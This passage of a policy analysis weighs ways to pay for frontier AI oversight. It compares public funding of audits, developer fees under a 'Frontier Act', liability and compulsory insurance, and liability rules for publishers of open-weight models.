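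Public funding could remove the fixed cost for developers instead of shifting it. Paying for the $1.5 million audit from the earlier example for 15 developers would cost $22.5 million a year, which is little for the federal government but more than twice the $10 million reportedly available to its own testing centre. Public funding would also mean evaluators no longer depend on fees from the companies they judge. The Frontier Act instead makes developers pay. However, an underfunded public tester would have a queue, and the wait would hurt small companies most.

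Liability costs a developer nothing in advance except what it spends on caution and insurance, and Sacks and Dickinson both prefer it to new agencies for something like this reason. It favours small firms partly because it deters them too little. A company with $10 million can't pay for a disaster that causes $1 billion in damage, the Frontier Act's threshold for catastrophic property damage, so it has less to lose from a lawsuit than Google does. Compulsory insurance would correct that but bring back the barrier to entry, since insurers would charge according to the danger of the model, not the size of its owner.

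For open weights, the details of a liability rule matter more than the choice of remedy. If publishers had to pay for any harm others caused with their models, few companies with assets to lose would publish a powerful one. If they had to pay only when they had been careless before release, testing a model with its safeguards removed would become a defence, and a publisher could know at release whether it had done enough.
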